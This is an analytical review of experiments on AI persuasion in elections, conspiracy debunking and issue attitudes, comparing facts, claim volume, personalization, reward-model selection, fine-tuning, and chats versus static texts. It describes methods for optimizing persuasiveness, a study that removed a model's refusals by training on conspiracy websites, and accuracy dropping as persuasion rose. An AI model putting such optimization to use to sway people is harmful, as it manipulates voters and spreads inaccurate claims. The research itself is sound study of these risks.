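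Participants picked the policy issue that mattered most to them, explained why, and gave their views on the candidates' positions on it. The model received these answers and then argued for a randomly chosen candidate, either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Before and after the conversation, they marked their preference on a scale from 0 (one candidate) to 100 (the other).

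Final preferences differed by 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland between people who had talked to one candidate's AI and people who had talked to the other's. These figures aren't directly comparable with the persuasive effects above, because they combine the effects of two AIs persuading people in opposite directions. If both effects were equally strong, each AI would have moved people by about 5 points.

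Some participants instead talked to a model instructed not to use facts. With that model, the gap was 5.9 points smaller in Canada, leaving about 4 points, and 7.7 points smaller in Poland, leaving about 2. The effects on voting intentions were less consistent. In Canada, the ban on facts cut the pro-Poilievre AI's effect from 9.8 to about 2.9 points, but the fall in the pro-Carney AI's effect was not significant. In Poland, the ban made no significant difference to intended votes in the first round.

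In Poland the researchers also tested a version that personalized its arguments much less. Its gap was 1.6 points smaller than the standard version's, a difference that was not significant (95% interval from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger). The researchers conclude that large effects don't require personalization, but the interval is wide enough that a loss of half the effect would also fit the data.

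The instructions that banned facts also forbade "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and any other persuasion based on reasons. In the journal's published review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an anonymous referee called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing" and asked why a ban on critical thinking should amount to an absence of facts. The authors had told referees in an earlier round that the model mostly replaced facts with storytelling.

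The standard instructions also told the model to address the person's concerns and counter their arguments, and the no-facts version left that out. Lin and colleagues' analysis of the conversations shows that the no-facts models used fewer counter-arguments as well as less evidence. The ban therefore took away facts, reasoning and some of the model's ability to answer objections. The results show that a model limited to stories and warmth persuades much less, but not how much of the loss came from having fewer facts.

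The effect was much smaller in the 2024 American presidential election, with a gap of 2.9 points between the pro-Trump and pro-Harris models. The authors suggest that additional facts had less effect because voters had already heard so much about Donald Trump and, to a lesser extent, Kamala Harris. If so, persuasion depends on how many facts are new to the listener. But the authors told the referees that, in the same experiment, responding to the person's arguments strongly predicted how persuasive the model was. This is only a correlation, and people who are open to persuasion may also be easier to respond to.

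### The number of claims or the right claim

No experiment described here varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomized instructions and models, which changed the number of claims along with much else. An instruction to lead with evidence, for example, changes the tone, structure and choice of arguments. The number of claims can also be a result of persuasion going well, because a model that holds people's interest, for whatever reason, gets more turns and so makes more claims. The limit on the AI's speed and length avoids this second problem, since conversations had the same number of turns with and without it, but the limit cut words and claims together.

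The claim counts in the expert-humans study don't quite fit the view that volume alone persuades either. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, and if that was a 54% rise, the debaters went from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. On the logarithmic scale, the step from 4.6 claims to 12 is about 85% as large as the step from 12 to 37, which increased the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have clearly beaten the coached debaters. The debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or used them to answer what the persuadee had just written.

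Long messages are not essential either, at least for conspiracy belief, since the concise version of the chat in *Just the facts* still worked.

The expert-humans team offers three explanations for why more claims are associated with more persuasion, and says its data cannot distinguish among them. Each claim might add a little persuasion on its own. People might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person is open to.

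The last explanation would make volume a substitute for knowing the person. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each claim has a 1 in 20 chance of being the one that moves a given persuadee, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n claims does so is then

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

The woman in Leeds wants to know who puts things right after a false match. If each claim about facial recognition has an independent 5% chance of addressing her question, the chance that at least one does is 23% with 5 claims, 46% with 12, and 85% with 37. A persuader who sends her 37 claims will therefore probably address it without reading her reply. A persuader who had understood her reply could choose claims with, say, a 40% chance each, and would need only five to reach 92%.

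This explanation could account for the small gain from personalization in the Levers study. A person's written reasons should help a model find the right argument sooner, but a model that sends a long list has probably included that argument already, so knowing which one it is adds little. The knowledge should matter more when a persuader can make only a few claims. None of these experiments combined a limit on message length with random assignment of whether the model knew the person's reasons.

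## The view that training adds more than the conversation does

Picking the right claim from a long list takes some knowledge of which claims change minds, and an ordinary language model has not been taught this directly. Its developers trained it to continue text and then to be useful to its users, usually without any record of which of its arguments had moved people on an attitude scale. Ratings from finished conversations can fill this gap, but the current person's replies can't, because they aren't scored. On this view, a persuader learns more from how thousands of earlier people responded to similar messages than from anything the current person can reveal.

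Most of the evidence comes from the Levers study. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded conversations and attitude ratings in their first experiment, then used them in two ways to build more persuasive systems for the second and third experiments.

### Copying conversations that worked

The simpler method was supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to write text like a set of examples. The researchers used persuasive conversations as the examples.

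1. They discarded all conversations held by the six weakest models, whose chats had persuaded less on average than a static message from GPT-4o.
2. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final attitude from facts such as the starting attitude, the issue, how much the person cared about it, and their age, education and politics.
3. They subtracted the prediction from the actual final attitude. Someone whom the formula expected to end at 60, and who ended at 78, scored +18.
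4. They kept the quarter of conversations with the highest scores, 10,302 in all, and trained on 9,270 of them. The others served as a test set.

They applied this to two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B. The numbers are billions of parameters (weights), so the larger model has about fifty times as many. For comparison, they kept versions of both models trained only in general conversation.

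Fine-tuning added 0.26 percentage points to the persuasive effect, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.17 to 0.69), although the fine-tuned models' claims were accurate 4.89 percentage points more often.

Step 3 is one plausible reason. A score of +18 may mean that the messages were unusually good, or that the person was unusually open to persuasion or careless with the slider. If differences between people cause most of the variation, the "highly persuasive" conversations are largely ordinary conversations with persuadable people, and copying them teaches the model little. Fine-tuning only on successes also gives the model no failures to compare them with, so the examples don't show which features made the difference.

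### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The reward model picked the best of 12 candidate replies at each turn in the second experiment and of 20 in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on all 56,283 usable conversations, not only the most persuasive ones, so it also learned from failures. It learned to predict both the final persuasive impact and how the person would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and feeling understood.

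For the two Llama models, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a version with fine-tuning, the reward model, both, or neither. The reward model added 2.32 pp on average (1.89 to 2.75) to a baseline of 7.3 pp. Adding fine-tuning to it made no detectable difference. The reward model's gain was larger for the smaller model, whose persuasive effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 pp, or 51%.

| Persuader | Candidates per turn | Effect without reward model | Effect with reward model | Difference |
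|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 pp | 8.97 pp | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 pp | 9.76 pp | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 pp | 8.09 pp | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 pp | 8.40 pp | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 pp | 11.50 pp | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 pp | 8.89 pp | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 pp | 9.66 pp | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 pp | 11.78 pp | +1.27 |
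| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 pp | 12.74 pp | +0.98 |

The small Llama with the reward model was more persuasive than the Llama fifty times its size without a reward model. It was also slightly more persuasive than the August 2024 GPT-4o, though that difference is within the margin of error.

Additional claims explain only part of this gain. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which would add about 0.35 pp at the study's estimated rate of 0.30 pp per claim. The observed gain was nearly seven times that. The rate comes from comparing strategies and may be too low for models that make few claims, but it would have to be far too low for the number of claims to explain the whole gain. The share of accurate claims also fell by 2.22 pp.

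The University of Oxford quotes Kobi Hackenburg, the study's lead author, as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because fine-tuning the small model's own weights barely helped. The model improved when a judge chose its replies, and that judge was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Hackenburg and his colleagues worry that people with little computing power could use these methods to get around the safeguards on proprietary models. Those people would still need a large set of rated conversations and either a proprietary judge or an open one that works as well, and the study didn't test an open judge.

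### Why frontier models gained less

The reward model improved the proprietary models much less, though some of them were among the most capable available in spring 2025. Their average gain across the two experiments was 0.63 pp (0.21 to 1.05) on a baseline of 9.8 pp. The gain was 0.80 pp in the third experiment and −0.08 pp in the second, but the interval for the second (−1.05 to 0.88) includes 0.80.

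Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' extensive training makes these models' answers more consistent, so the 12 or 20 candidates resemble one another and the reward model has less to choose from. A simple approximation shows how this would work. Suppose the persuasiveness of candidate replies follows a bell curve. The expected gain from sending the highest-scoring one is then

gain = r × s × c

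s is the standard deviation of the candidates' persuasiveness, r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the candidates' true persuasiveness, and c depends only on the number of candidates. c is about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, so going from 12 to 20 raises the gain by only about 15%. If s is halved, the gain halves too.

If each conversation is treated as one choice, r × s is about 1.4 pp for the Llama models and 0.4 pp for the proprietary models in the third experiment. This is a simplification, because the selection happens at every turn. The paper's explanation assumes that s fell. But a lower r would give the same result, and the reward model may be worse at ranking several good replies than at telling a good reply from a clumsy one. The researchers compared how widely the reward scores spread for each model, but this can't settle whether r or s fell, because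 scores also bunch together when the reward model misses real differences.

### Selection and reinforcement learning

The Levers study classes reward modelling as a form of post-training, but the method trained the judge and left the persuader's weights unchanged. It therefore works with any model that can produce several replies, including proprietary models whose weights are inaccessible.

The reward model is also limited to choosing among the answers the persuader writes. If the persuader would write a particularly good answer once in a hundred attempts, the chance that at least one appears among 12 candidates is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. With 20 candidates, it is 18%.

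Reinforcement learning would use the same reward model scores to adjust the persuader's weights, making high-scoring replies more likely. After many rounds, a reply that used to appear once in a hundred attempts might appear most of the time, and the next round would start from there. The finished model would also need to write only one reply per turn. The risk is that a reward model trained on one set of conversations may give high scores to odd text that persuades nobody, and heavy optimization would push the persuader towards that text. Choosing among 12 ordinary replies limits the damage from such errors.

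Nobody in the Levers experiments talked to a persuader trained this way. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to persuade, but the model was persuading another language model.

Hackenburg and colleagues give a different reason for calling their result "likely a lower bound" on what a reward model can do. All the candidate replies at a given turn came from the same strategy instruction. In a conversation randomly assigned to deep canvassing, the reward model could pick the best deep-canvassing reply but not one built on facts. The facts instruction was about 3.8 percentage points more persuasive than deep canvassing, so the reward model could not use some of the largest differences between replies. Hackenburg and colleagues expect selecting across strategies to do better. That seems likely for conversations that start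 with a weak strategy, but those already using the facts instruction would have less to gain.

### More computing power or better training

Outcome data would matter less if bigger models simply persuaded better, because anyone could wait for the next model. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of size on persuasion with 17 base models, meaning models without any persuasion training. They estimated each model's scale from the number of arithmetic operations used to train it on text, which was more than ten thousand times higher for the largest model than for the smallest.

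Scale clearly helps at the low end. In the first experiment, a model with half a billion parameters had an effect of 1.24 pp, barely distinguishable from zero, while Llama 3.1 405B reached 8.70 pp. Across all the models, ten times more compute went with 1.59 pp more persuasion (1.07 to 2.13). Among open models that had all received the same conversational training, the figure was 1.83 pp. The relationship is logarithmic:

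expected gain = 1.59 pp × log₁₀(multiple of compute)

A model with ten times the compute of 2025 frontier models should therefore gain 1.59 percentage points, and one with a hundred times the compute should gain 3.19 points.

Among the proprietary models alone, the estimated gain was 0.32 pp for each tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This doesn't show that scale stops mattering, since the interval includes 1.59 pp. Developers trained these models in different, undisclosed ways, and outsiders had to estimate how much compute they used. Still, Grok-3 persuaded less than the March 2025 GPT-4o (9.05 against 11.76 pp), despite having an estimated twelve times the compute of GPT-4o.

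The study's most quoted comparison is between two versions of GPT-4o, which it treats as equal in scale and different only in later training. The March 2025 version was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gap than the gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. That figure pools conversations with and without the reward model. Without the reward model, the gap was 3.15 pp, just under the hundredfold prediction. Either way, the gap was far larger than the gain predicted from ten times the compute.

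This is good evidence that training after the initial text-learning stage can change persuasiveness a lot. It is much weaker evidence that training on persuasion outcomes does so, because OpenAI has not disclosed what changed between the versions. It may have been aiming for longer, more informative or more agreeable answers, with persuasiveness as a side effect. The share of accurate claims also fell by 12.53 percentage points between the two versions. The reward model's gain is the only one in the study that certainly came from training on measured attitude change, and it was about 1 percentage point on the most persuasive models.

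### The reward model also depends on the person's replies

The more serious problem for the training view is that even this gain may depend on the conversation. The reward model reads the person's replies, so its gain could come from learning which messages work on most people or from adapting better to the individual.

After the woman in Leeds mentions her brother, the persuader writes 12 replies. Some explain what happens after a false match, and others go back to arrests. The reward model might score a reply about false matches highest because it has learned that addressing the last objection tends to persuade. Or it might score a reply highest because it is clear, specific and confident, which would have worked equally well on someone else. The first would be in-conversation adaptation improved by training, and the second would be a gain from training alone. Persuasive effects measured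 at the end of the chat look the same in both cases.

For half the participants, the system also had the person's starting attitude, written reasons, and demographic and political details. Among the Llama models in the second experiment, this information added 0.89 pp when the reward model chose the replies and 0.94 pp when the reward model worked with a fine-tuned persuader. Without the reward model, it added 0.25 pp, or 0.02 pp with fine-tuning alone. This pattern would be expected if the reward model had learned to match replies to people. But the intervals overlap, and the pattern reversed in the third experiment, with proprietary models, where the information added 0.77 pp without the reward model and 0.35 pp with it.

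A direct test would compare two reward models trained on the same conversations, except that one would never receive the persuadee's messages, either in training or in use. That model would score each candidate message using only the issue and the persuader's earlier messages. If it still produced most of the 2.32 pp gain, training had mainly taught lessons that don't depend on the persuadee's replies. If most of the gain disappeared, training had worked by making better use of those replies. The Levers experiments used only a reward model that receives the replies.

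An advocate of the training view could say that the distinction doesn't matter in practice, because the persuader would not have chosen those replies without outcome data. That is a fair point about who can build a persuasive system, but it doesn't support the claim that training adds more than the conversation does, since the trained component may need the conversation to work.

### Training a writer of static texts

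People reading a static text can't reply to it, so any gain from training is separate from in-conversation adaptation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested static texts on 835 Americans. Each participant read ten texts on divisive questions, such as whether Washington, DC and Puerto Rico should become states, and rated their view before and after each one.

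The team started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B already modified to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages. They first trained it to imitate conspiracy websites, which overrode its refusals because it still turned down instructions to write persuasively. They then used supervised fine-tuning on arguments from a public persuasion dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. Finally, they paired arguments from the dataset for the same claim and trained the model to prefer the one rated as having moved its readers more, a method called preference optimization.

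Separate groups read texts from the model after each stage, and other groups read texts by GPT-4 or neutral texts. The models tailored every text except the neutral ones to the reader's age, politics, personal values and other details.

Readers of the model trained on persuasive arguments changed their attitudes 73% more than readers of the conspiracy-trained model, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations (d = 0.30). Preference optimization then added almost nothing (d = 0.03).

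Dalmiere and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is an effective way to train persuasiveness. But their result fits poorly with the view that measured attitude change is what matters. The fine-tuning stage used claims and arguments without their ratings. Only the preference stage used the record of who had changed their mind, and that stage didn't help. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the model may already have learned most of what it could from the dataset during fine-tuning, since both stages drew on the same data. They also note that failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two models were equally persuasive.

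Fine-tuning worked here but failed in the Levers study, probably because the models had different starting points. The Llama models in the Levers experiments could already converse well and had instructions to persuade. A model just trained on conspiracy websites had more room to improve, and this study did not compare it with a version that skipped that stage. The GPT-4 results also raise doubts about the measurements. GPT-4's persuasive, personalized texts moved people no more than its neutral ones did (d = −0.01), whereas static messages from a related model did change attitudes in the Levers study. The team did not preregister the experiment, and the effect of training varied with readers' initial attitudes.

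### Replies in ordinary chat logs as a training signal

Researchers have to pay for each survey that collects attitude ratings, while companies with popular chatbots collect users' reactions for free. Several projects have tried to train models on these reactions. The projects aim for helpful answers and do not measure persuasion, but their methods could also work for training persuasive models.

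*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the "love" reactions that people attach to a chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The method trains a reward model to predict whether an answer will get a love reaction, based on that answer and up to ten turns of conversation. Unlike the Levers procedure, it then uses these predictions to update the chatbot's weights, along with reward models for helpfulness and safety. Those two models are a sensible precaution, because people can love an answer that flatters them or tells them what they want to hear.

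Written replies are far more common than reactions and contain more information. When someone types "no, I meant the other one", the message shows both that the last answer failed and why. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two large collections of real chats, WildChat and LMSYS. They tested whether a model improves more when it is trained on the content of the feedback, such as a request for clarification, as well as on whether the feedback was positive or negative. It did on a benchmark of short questions written by people, but not on one with longer and more complex questions. They describe the signal as noisy.

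A more direct method appears in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026). It starts from the observation that a model often corrects itself once a user complains. The method therefore goes back to the original answer and calculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) twice, once as the model wrote it and once as if the model had already seen the user's follow-up:

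signal for a token = log(probability given the follow-up) − log(probability without it)

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint had been in the model's input, the model would have been unlikely to write the rest of the sentence, so those words get a negative signal.

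Applied to persuasion, this method would train the model on how it adapted to earlier replies. The Leeds woman's question about false matches would make the model more likely to explain the complaints procedure, even in its opening message to someone else. After enough conversations, the model would answer common objections before anyone raised them, so the next person's reply would add less. An objection held by only one person would have little effect on the model.

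A reply is a poor substitute for a measured change in attitude. Someone who argues back may be reconsidering, and a persuader trained to avoid complaints could learn to drop the contentious arguments that persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues had both replies and measurements of attitude change, and they judged their reward model by how well it predicted persuasion.

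## Does a conversation beat a fixed message?

A model that knows which arguments work could put the best of them in a fixed message. To test whether conversation adds anything, researchers can compare people who chat with the model to people who read a fixed message arguing for the same position. The 2024 conspiracy experiments had no fixed-message group, and the studies that did include one have conflicting results.

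If a conversation persuades people more than a fixed message, that result would fit both the adaptation view and the volume view. If adaptation explains the difference, the conversation should persuade more even than a text with the same information, whereas if volume explains it, a long enough text should persuade as much as the conversation. The training view makes no clear prediction, because the same trained model can write the text and hold the conversation.

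### Experiments in which the conversation won

The Levers study made the largest comparison, to test its premise that talking with a model persuades more than reading what it writes. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants talk with GPT-4o and others read about 200 words by the same model. The conversation moved attitudes 2.94 pp further than the text, a gain of 41%. The third experiment used GPT-4.5 for both formats, and the gain was 3.60 pp, or 52%. If the two formats were equally persuasive, a gap as large as either of these would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

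Dividing the gain in points by the gain in per cent gives the effect of the text on its own:

effect of the static message = 2.94 / 0.41 ≈ 7.2 pp

The conversation with GPT-4o must therefore have reached about 10.1 pp. The same calculation for GPT-4.5 gives about 6.9 pp for the text and 10.5 pp for the conversation. The text thus had 71% of the conversation's effect with GPT-4o and 66% with GPT-4.5. Reading it takes 50 seconds at 240 words a minute, while the political conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain such a conversation outside a paid survey. A campaign that could find two readers for every person willing to chat would change opinion more in total with the text.

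For the third experiment, the researchers left out conversations in which the reward model chose GPT-4.5's replies, since GPT-4.5 had written the static messages without the reward model. They did not match the conversations and static messages for length or number of facts.

A chat also demands more of people than a short text. If unpersuaded participants were more likely to quit the chat, it would look more persuasive than it was. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after learning their task, and the rate varied a little between groups. The main results stayed the same when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out kept their original opinion.

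These gaps are in attitudes measured right after the chat or text. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. That figure covers only conversations, so it doesn't show whether their lead over the text lasted.

The lead was much larger in two experiments on conspiracy theories about breaking news, which New Atlas describes. Researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon ran one in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and the other shortly after the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All 1,514 participants were American adults who held conspiratorial beliefs about the event. They described their theory and their evidence for it, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

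- a conversation of at least five rounds with a debunking chatbot built on Google's Gemini models, which took just under seven minutes on average
- a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information about the event, backed by citations
- an unrelated chat about whether cats or dogs make better companions, as the control.

The chatbot lowered confidence by about 7 points compared with the control group. Cornell University put the chatbot's effect at roughly five to seven times that of the fact sheet. If both figures refer to the same measure, the fact sheet lowered confidence by about 1.0 to 1.4 points.

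*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, a working paper on the Trump experiment alone (789 participants), finds that belief was 0.38 standard deviations lower in the chatbot group than in the other two groups combined. It reports that some Democrats thought the attempt was faked and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. This may explain why the fact sheet did so badly, since one sheet had to address both theories, while the chatbot could argue against the one each person had described.

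The 15-item sheet is also a weak comparison because it listed information, whereas the Levers texts argued for a position. Someone who thinks the shooting was staged can read 15 accurate statements about it and find nothing that contradicts the theory. The working paper's language analysis suggests that the chatbot succeeded by encouraging critical thinking and caution about drawing conclusions, as well as by rebutting claims with facts. A static text could encourage caution too, but the researchers did not compare the chat with one that did.

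The researchers surveyed participants in the Trump experiment again after a second attempt on his life two months later. New Atlas reports that people who had talked with the chatbot had about half the other groups' odds of believing that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from the public. The working paper makes the stronger claim that they were half as likely to believe conspiracies about it. If 50% of the other groups held such a belief, half the odds would mean 33% of the chatbot group did, and half the likelihood would mean 25%. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment gave less conclusive results.

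Vaccination is a harder test for dialogue because health agencies already publish leaflets written to answer parents' usual worries. *Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, lists a working paper whose title calls conversations with parents about the HPV vaccine effective. Outperforming such a leaflet would be much harder than outperforming no information.

### Experiments in which the formats tied

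Argyle and colleagues designed their study to find out whether interaction and customization add anything to a good generic argument. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with American adults, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on how far schools should control teachers' handling of controversial topics (1,819 people). GPT-4 always argued against the participant's starting view. People with neutral views heard a randomly chosen side in the schools experiment, but a programming error in the immigration experiment gave all of them arguments for more immigration. Each experiment had six groups of a little over 300 people:

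- a single generic message
- a single message customized to the person's demographic details and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly for the position
- a six-turn "motivational interview", modelled on a counselling technique in which questions lead people to voice their own reasons for changing
- two control groups, which read or chatted about board games.

In both kinds of persuasive conversation, the model also had information about the participant's background. The researchers predicted that the motivational interview would be most persuasive, followed by the direct conversation, the customized message and the generic message.

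Argyle and colleagues found persuasive effects of about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with the generic message, the customized message and the direct conversation doing about equally well. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and its effect on immigration was not significant. The results were similar when people were asked whether they would vote for a candidate who held the position. Interaction made a difference on only one outcome, in the schools experiment, where both kinds of conversation made people more willing to see their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect. Argyle and colleagues suggest this may be because the model often argued for tolerance of diversity when it discussed schools.

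Israeli participants also changed their answers about as often after reading as after chatting. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) compared human and AI persuaders in Hebrew on five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the state should tax foods high in saturated fat. They assigned 200 people, 50 per group, to read paragraphs by a person or by GPT-4, or to chat on Telegram with a person or a GPT-4 bot. The human paragraphs were three or four sentences per question. A second model shortened the bot's chat messages and rewrote them in the participant's own style.

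| Partner | After reading | After chatting |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.2% of answers changed | 23.6% of answers changed |
| GPT-4 | 18.4% of answers changed | 19.2% of answers changed |

The experiment was too small to establish Havin and Kleinman's conclusion that the format made no meaningful difference. Each group gave 250 answers. If those answers are treated as independent, a rough calculation gives a range for the gap between GPT-4's two formats from 6 points in favor of the text to 8 points in favor of the chat. Answers from the same person probably aren't independent, so the true range is probably wider. A 41% gain like the one in the Levers study would have raised 18.4% to about 26%, a gap of 7.5 points, which falls within that range.

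The measure is also flawed because no control group answered the questions twice without any persuasion, so some of the changed answers may come from people wavering on a question they had no firm view about. Havin and Kleinman found that people generally changed their answers more often when their partner had disagreed with them, particularly in the chats, as one would expect if the partner persuaded them. But people who read the bot's paragraphs sometimes changed their answers even when the paragraph agreed with them. Agreement should not change a reader's answer, so some of the 18.4% is probably noise.

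### Why a meta-analysis doesn't settle it

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Overall, language models and human persuaders were about equally persuasive (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.53). The paper found no significant difference between the 8 estimates from one-shot messages and the 4 from interactive conversations. The estimate for one-shot messages was 0.048 standard deviations lower, with an interval from 0.200 lower to 0.101 higher.

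That test answers a different question. Every estimate in the meta-analysis is a model's lead over human persuaders, so the comparison of formats measures this:

difference = (model − human, in static texts) − (model − human, in conversations)

Suppose a model moves people by 7 pp and a human writer by 6 in static texts, and by 10 and 9 pp in conversation. Conversation adds 3 pp for both, but the model's lead is 1 pp in each format, so the difference in the formula is zero. The meta-analysis therefore shows only that interaction did not clearly favor models over people. Because it required every study to have a human persuader, it also could not include designs like that of Argyle and colleagues or the Levers study, which compare the formats directly.

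The analysis by Hölbling and colleagues is also limited by its small number of studies. When they analyzed format, AI model and subject together, one-shot messages were 0.494 standard deviations weaker than interactive ones. This gap was statistically significant and about ten times the earlier one. However, they warn that their statistical model, which calculated six numbers from 12 estimates, may be fitting noise.

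Their table of studies shows that the data could do little to separate the effects of format, model and subject. It lists seven estimates from static texts and five from conversations, not eight and four. All the estimates for Claude come from conversations, and all those for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from static texts. GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its texts were about health. No model family was tested on the same subject in both formats. A statistical model can still produce an estimate by assuming that the three effects add up, but these 12 estimates can't test that assumption.

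### Why the results disagree

Hackenburg and colleagues call their result conclusive and note that it contrasts sharply with the smaller study by Argyle and colleagues. The two may conflict less than this suggests. If conversation multiplies the effect of a text, a gain of 41% to 52% on the 2.5 to 4 pp that Argyle and colleagues observed would be only 1.0 to 2.1 pp. Argyle and colleagues calculated that the smallest difference they could reliably detect was about 1.5 pp, so they could have missed a gain in this range.

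If conversation instead adds about 3 pp whatever the strength of the text, Argyle and colleagues should have detected it easily. The Levers study can't be used to distinguish these two possibilities, because its two static messages were almost equally strong. But even a gain of 1 to 2 pp should have tended to put the direct conversation ahead of the generic message in both of Argyle and colleagues' experiments, and they found that the two had similar effects. Their experiments had too little power to rule out a small advantage for conversation, but that isn't evidence that one existed.

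The table below shows what each text was compared with. The ratio I is the text's effect divided by the conversation's, calculated from the published figures.

| Experiment | Static text | Conversation | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | About 200 words of argument | 7 turns, 9 minutes on average | 71% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | About 200 words of argument | 7 turns, 9 minutes on average | 66% |
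| Trump and Kirk experiments, in New Atlas | 15-item fact sheet | At least 5 rounds, about 7 minutes | 14–20% |
| Argyle and colleagues | One generic message | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | About 100% |
| Havin and Kleinman, GPT-4 | One paragraph per question | Open-ended chat on five questions | 96%, without a control group |

Longer conversations may do better. The chats that clearly beat a text lasted seven to nine minutes, while the whole experience in Argyle and colleagues' study took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Their conversations had almost as many turns as those in the Levers study, so each turn must have been much shorter, leaving less room for evidence. Argyle and colleagues chose short conversations deliberately and accept that longer ones might give a different result. Havin and Kleinman set no limit on length, but their participants had to cover five subjects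 in one chat. The evidence for this pattern comes from only a handful of studies, which also differ in country, topic and model.

The fact sheet probably did so much worse than the other texts because of its quality. It achieved at most a fifth of the conversation's effect, while the texts that argued a case achieved at least two-thirds. Quality does not explain why the generic message tied with conversation in Argyle and colleagues' study. That message moved people by at most 4 pp, compared with about 7 pp for the static messages in the Levers study. The conversations fell further short, moving people by 4 pp or less, compared with about 10 pp in the Levers study. The instructions may be partly responsible. GPT-4 wrote the static message as an expert in persuading the public, but in the direct conversation it also had to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. In the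 motivational interview, it could not introduce new arguments at all.

Argyle and colleagues did more than the Levers team to check that both formats made the same case. For each participant, GPT-4o summarized the model's core argument in one sentence. The researchers converted each summary into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, then reduced these to two for plotting. Summaries from the four persuasive groups overlapped heavily, while the full texts formed separate clusters. So the style differed between groups, but the main argument was largely the same. But a one-sentence summary can't show how much evidence supported the argument. "Immigrants help the economy" could summarize a message with two facts or a conversation with 20.

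*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* used a stricter control, giving essay readers and chatbot users the same five arguments and five facts. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 versions of the essay for each topic so that the result would not depend on one piece of writing. The paper reports that people rated the chatbot experience higher than the essay, and that the chatbot made the topic seem more important to them. The reported gain in memory, measured by a quiz 24 hours later, came from a third format, a text-based game built on the same facts. Its players scored higher than the essay readers, although they thought they had learned less.

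The ratings in that study are therefore a poor guide to what people remembered. Longer sessions and wordier participants were also linked more to better impressions than to better learning. People often rate conversations highly for learning and enjoyment, but such ratings don't establish that the conversation taught them more. The study does suggest that a conversation can make a topic seem more important without adding facts. But it relied partly on people's own reports of how they had changed, and its topics were recycling and public transport, on which many people already agree with the message.

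Even a fixed list of facts doesn't guarantee identical content. According to the study's list, using public transport can cut a person's transport emissions "by up to 50%". In the sample conversation, the chatbot makes the stronger claim that it cuts them by 50%.

Differences in topic could matter, but there is little evidence that they do. Americans hear about immigration constantly, so GPT-4 may have had little new to add, whether in one message or six. For its first ten issues, the Levers team chose positions with moderate public support so that people could move in either direction. However, Argyle and colleagues found that the formats tied on both of their topics, with no significant differences among people who started on the left, the right or in the middle. Their choice to argue only against people's existing views doesn't explain their small effects either, since people who initially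 disagreed moved more than average in the Levers study (15.2 pp against 9.4). Conspiracy belief is the best case for a topic effect, because believers' theories vary so much.

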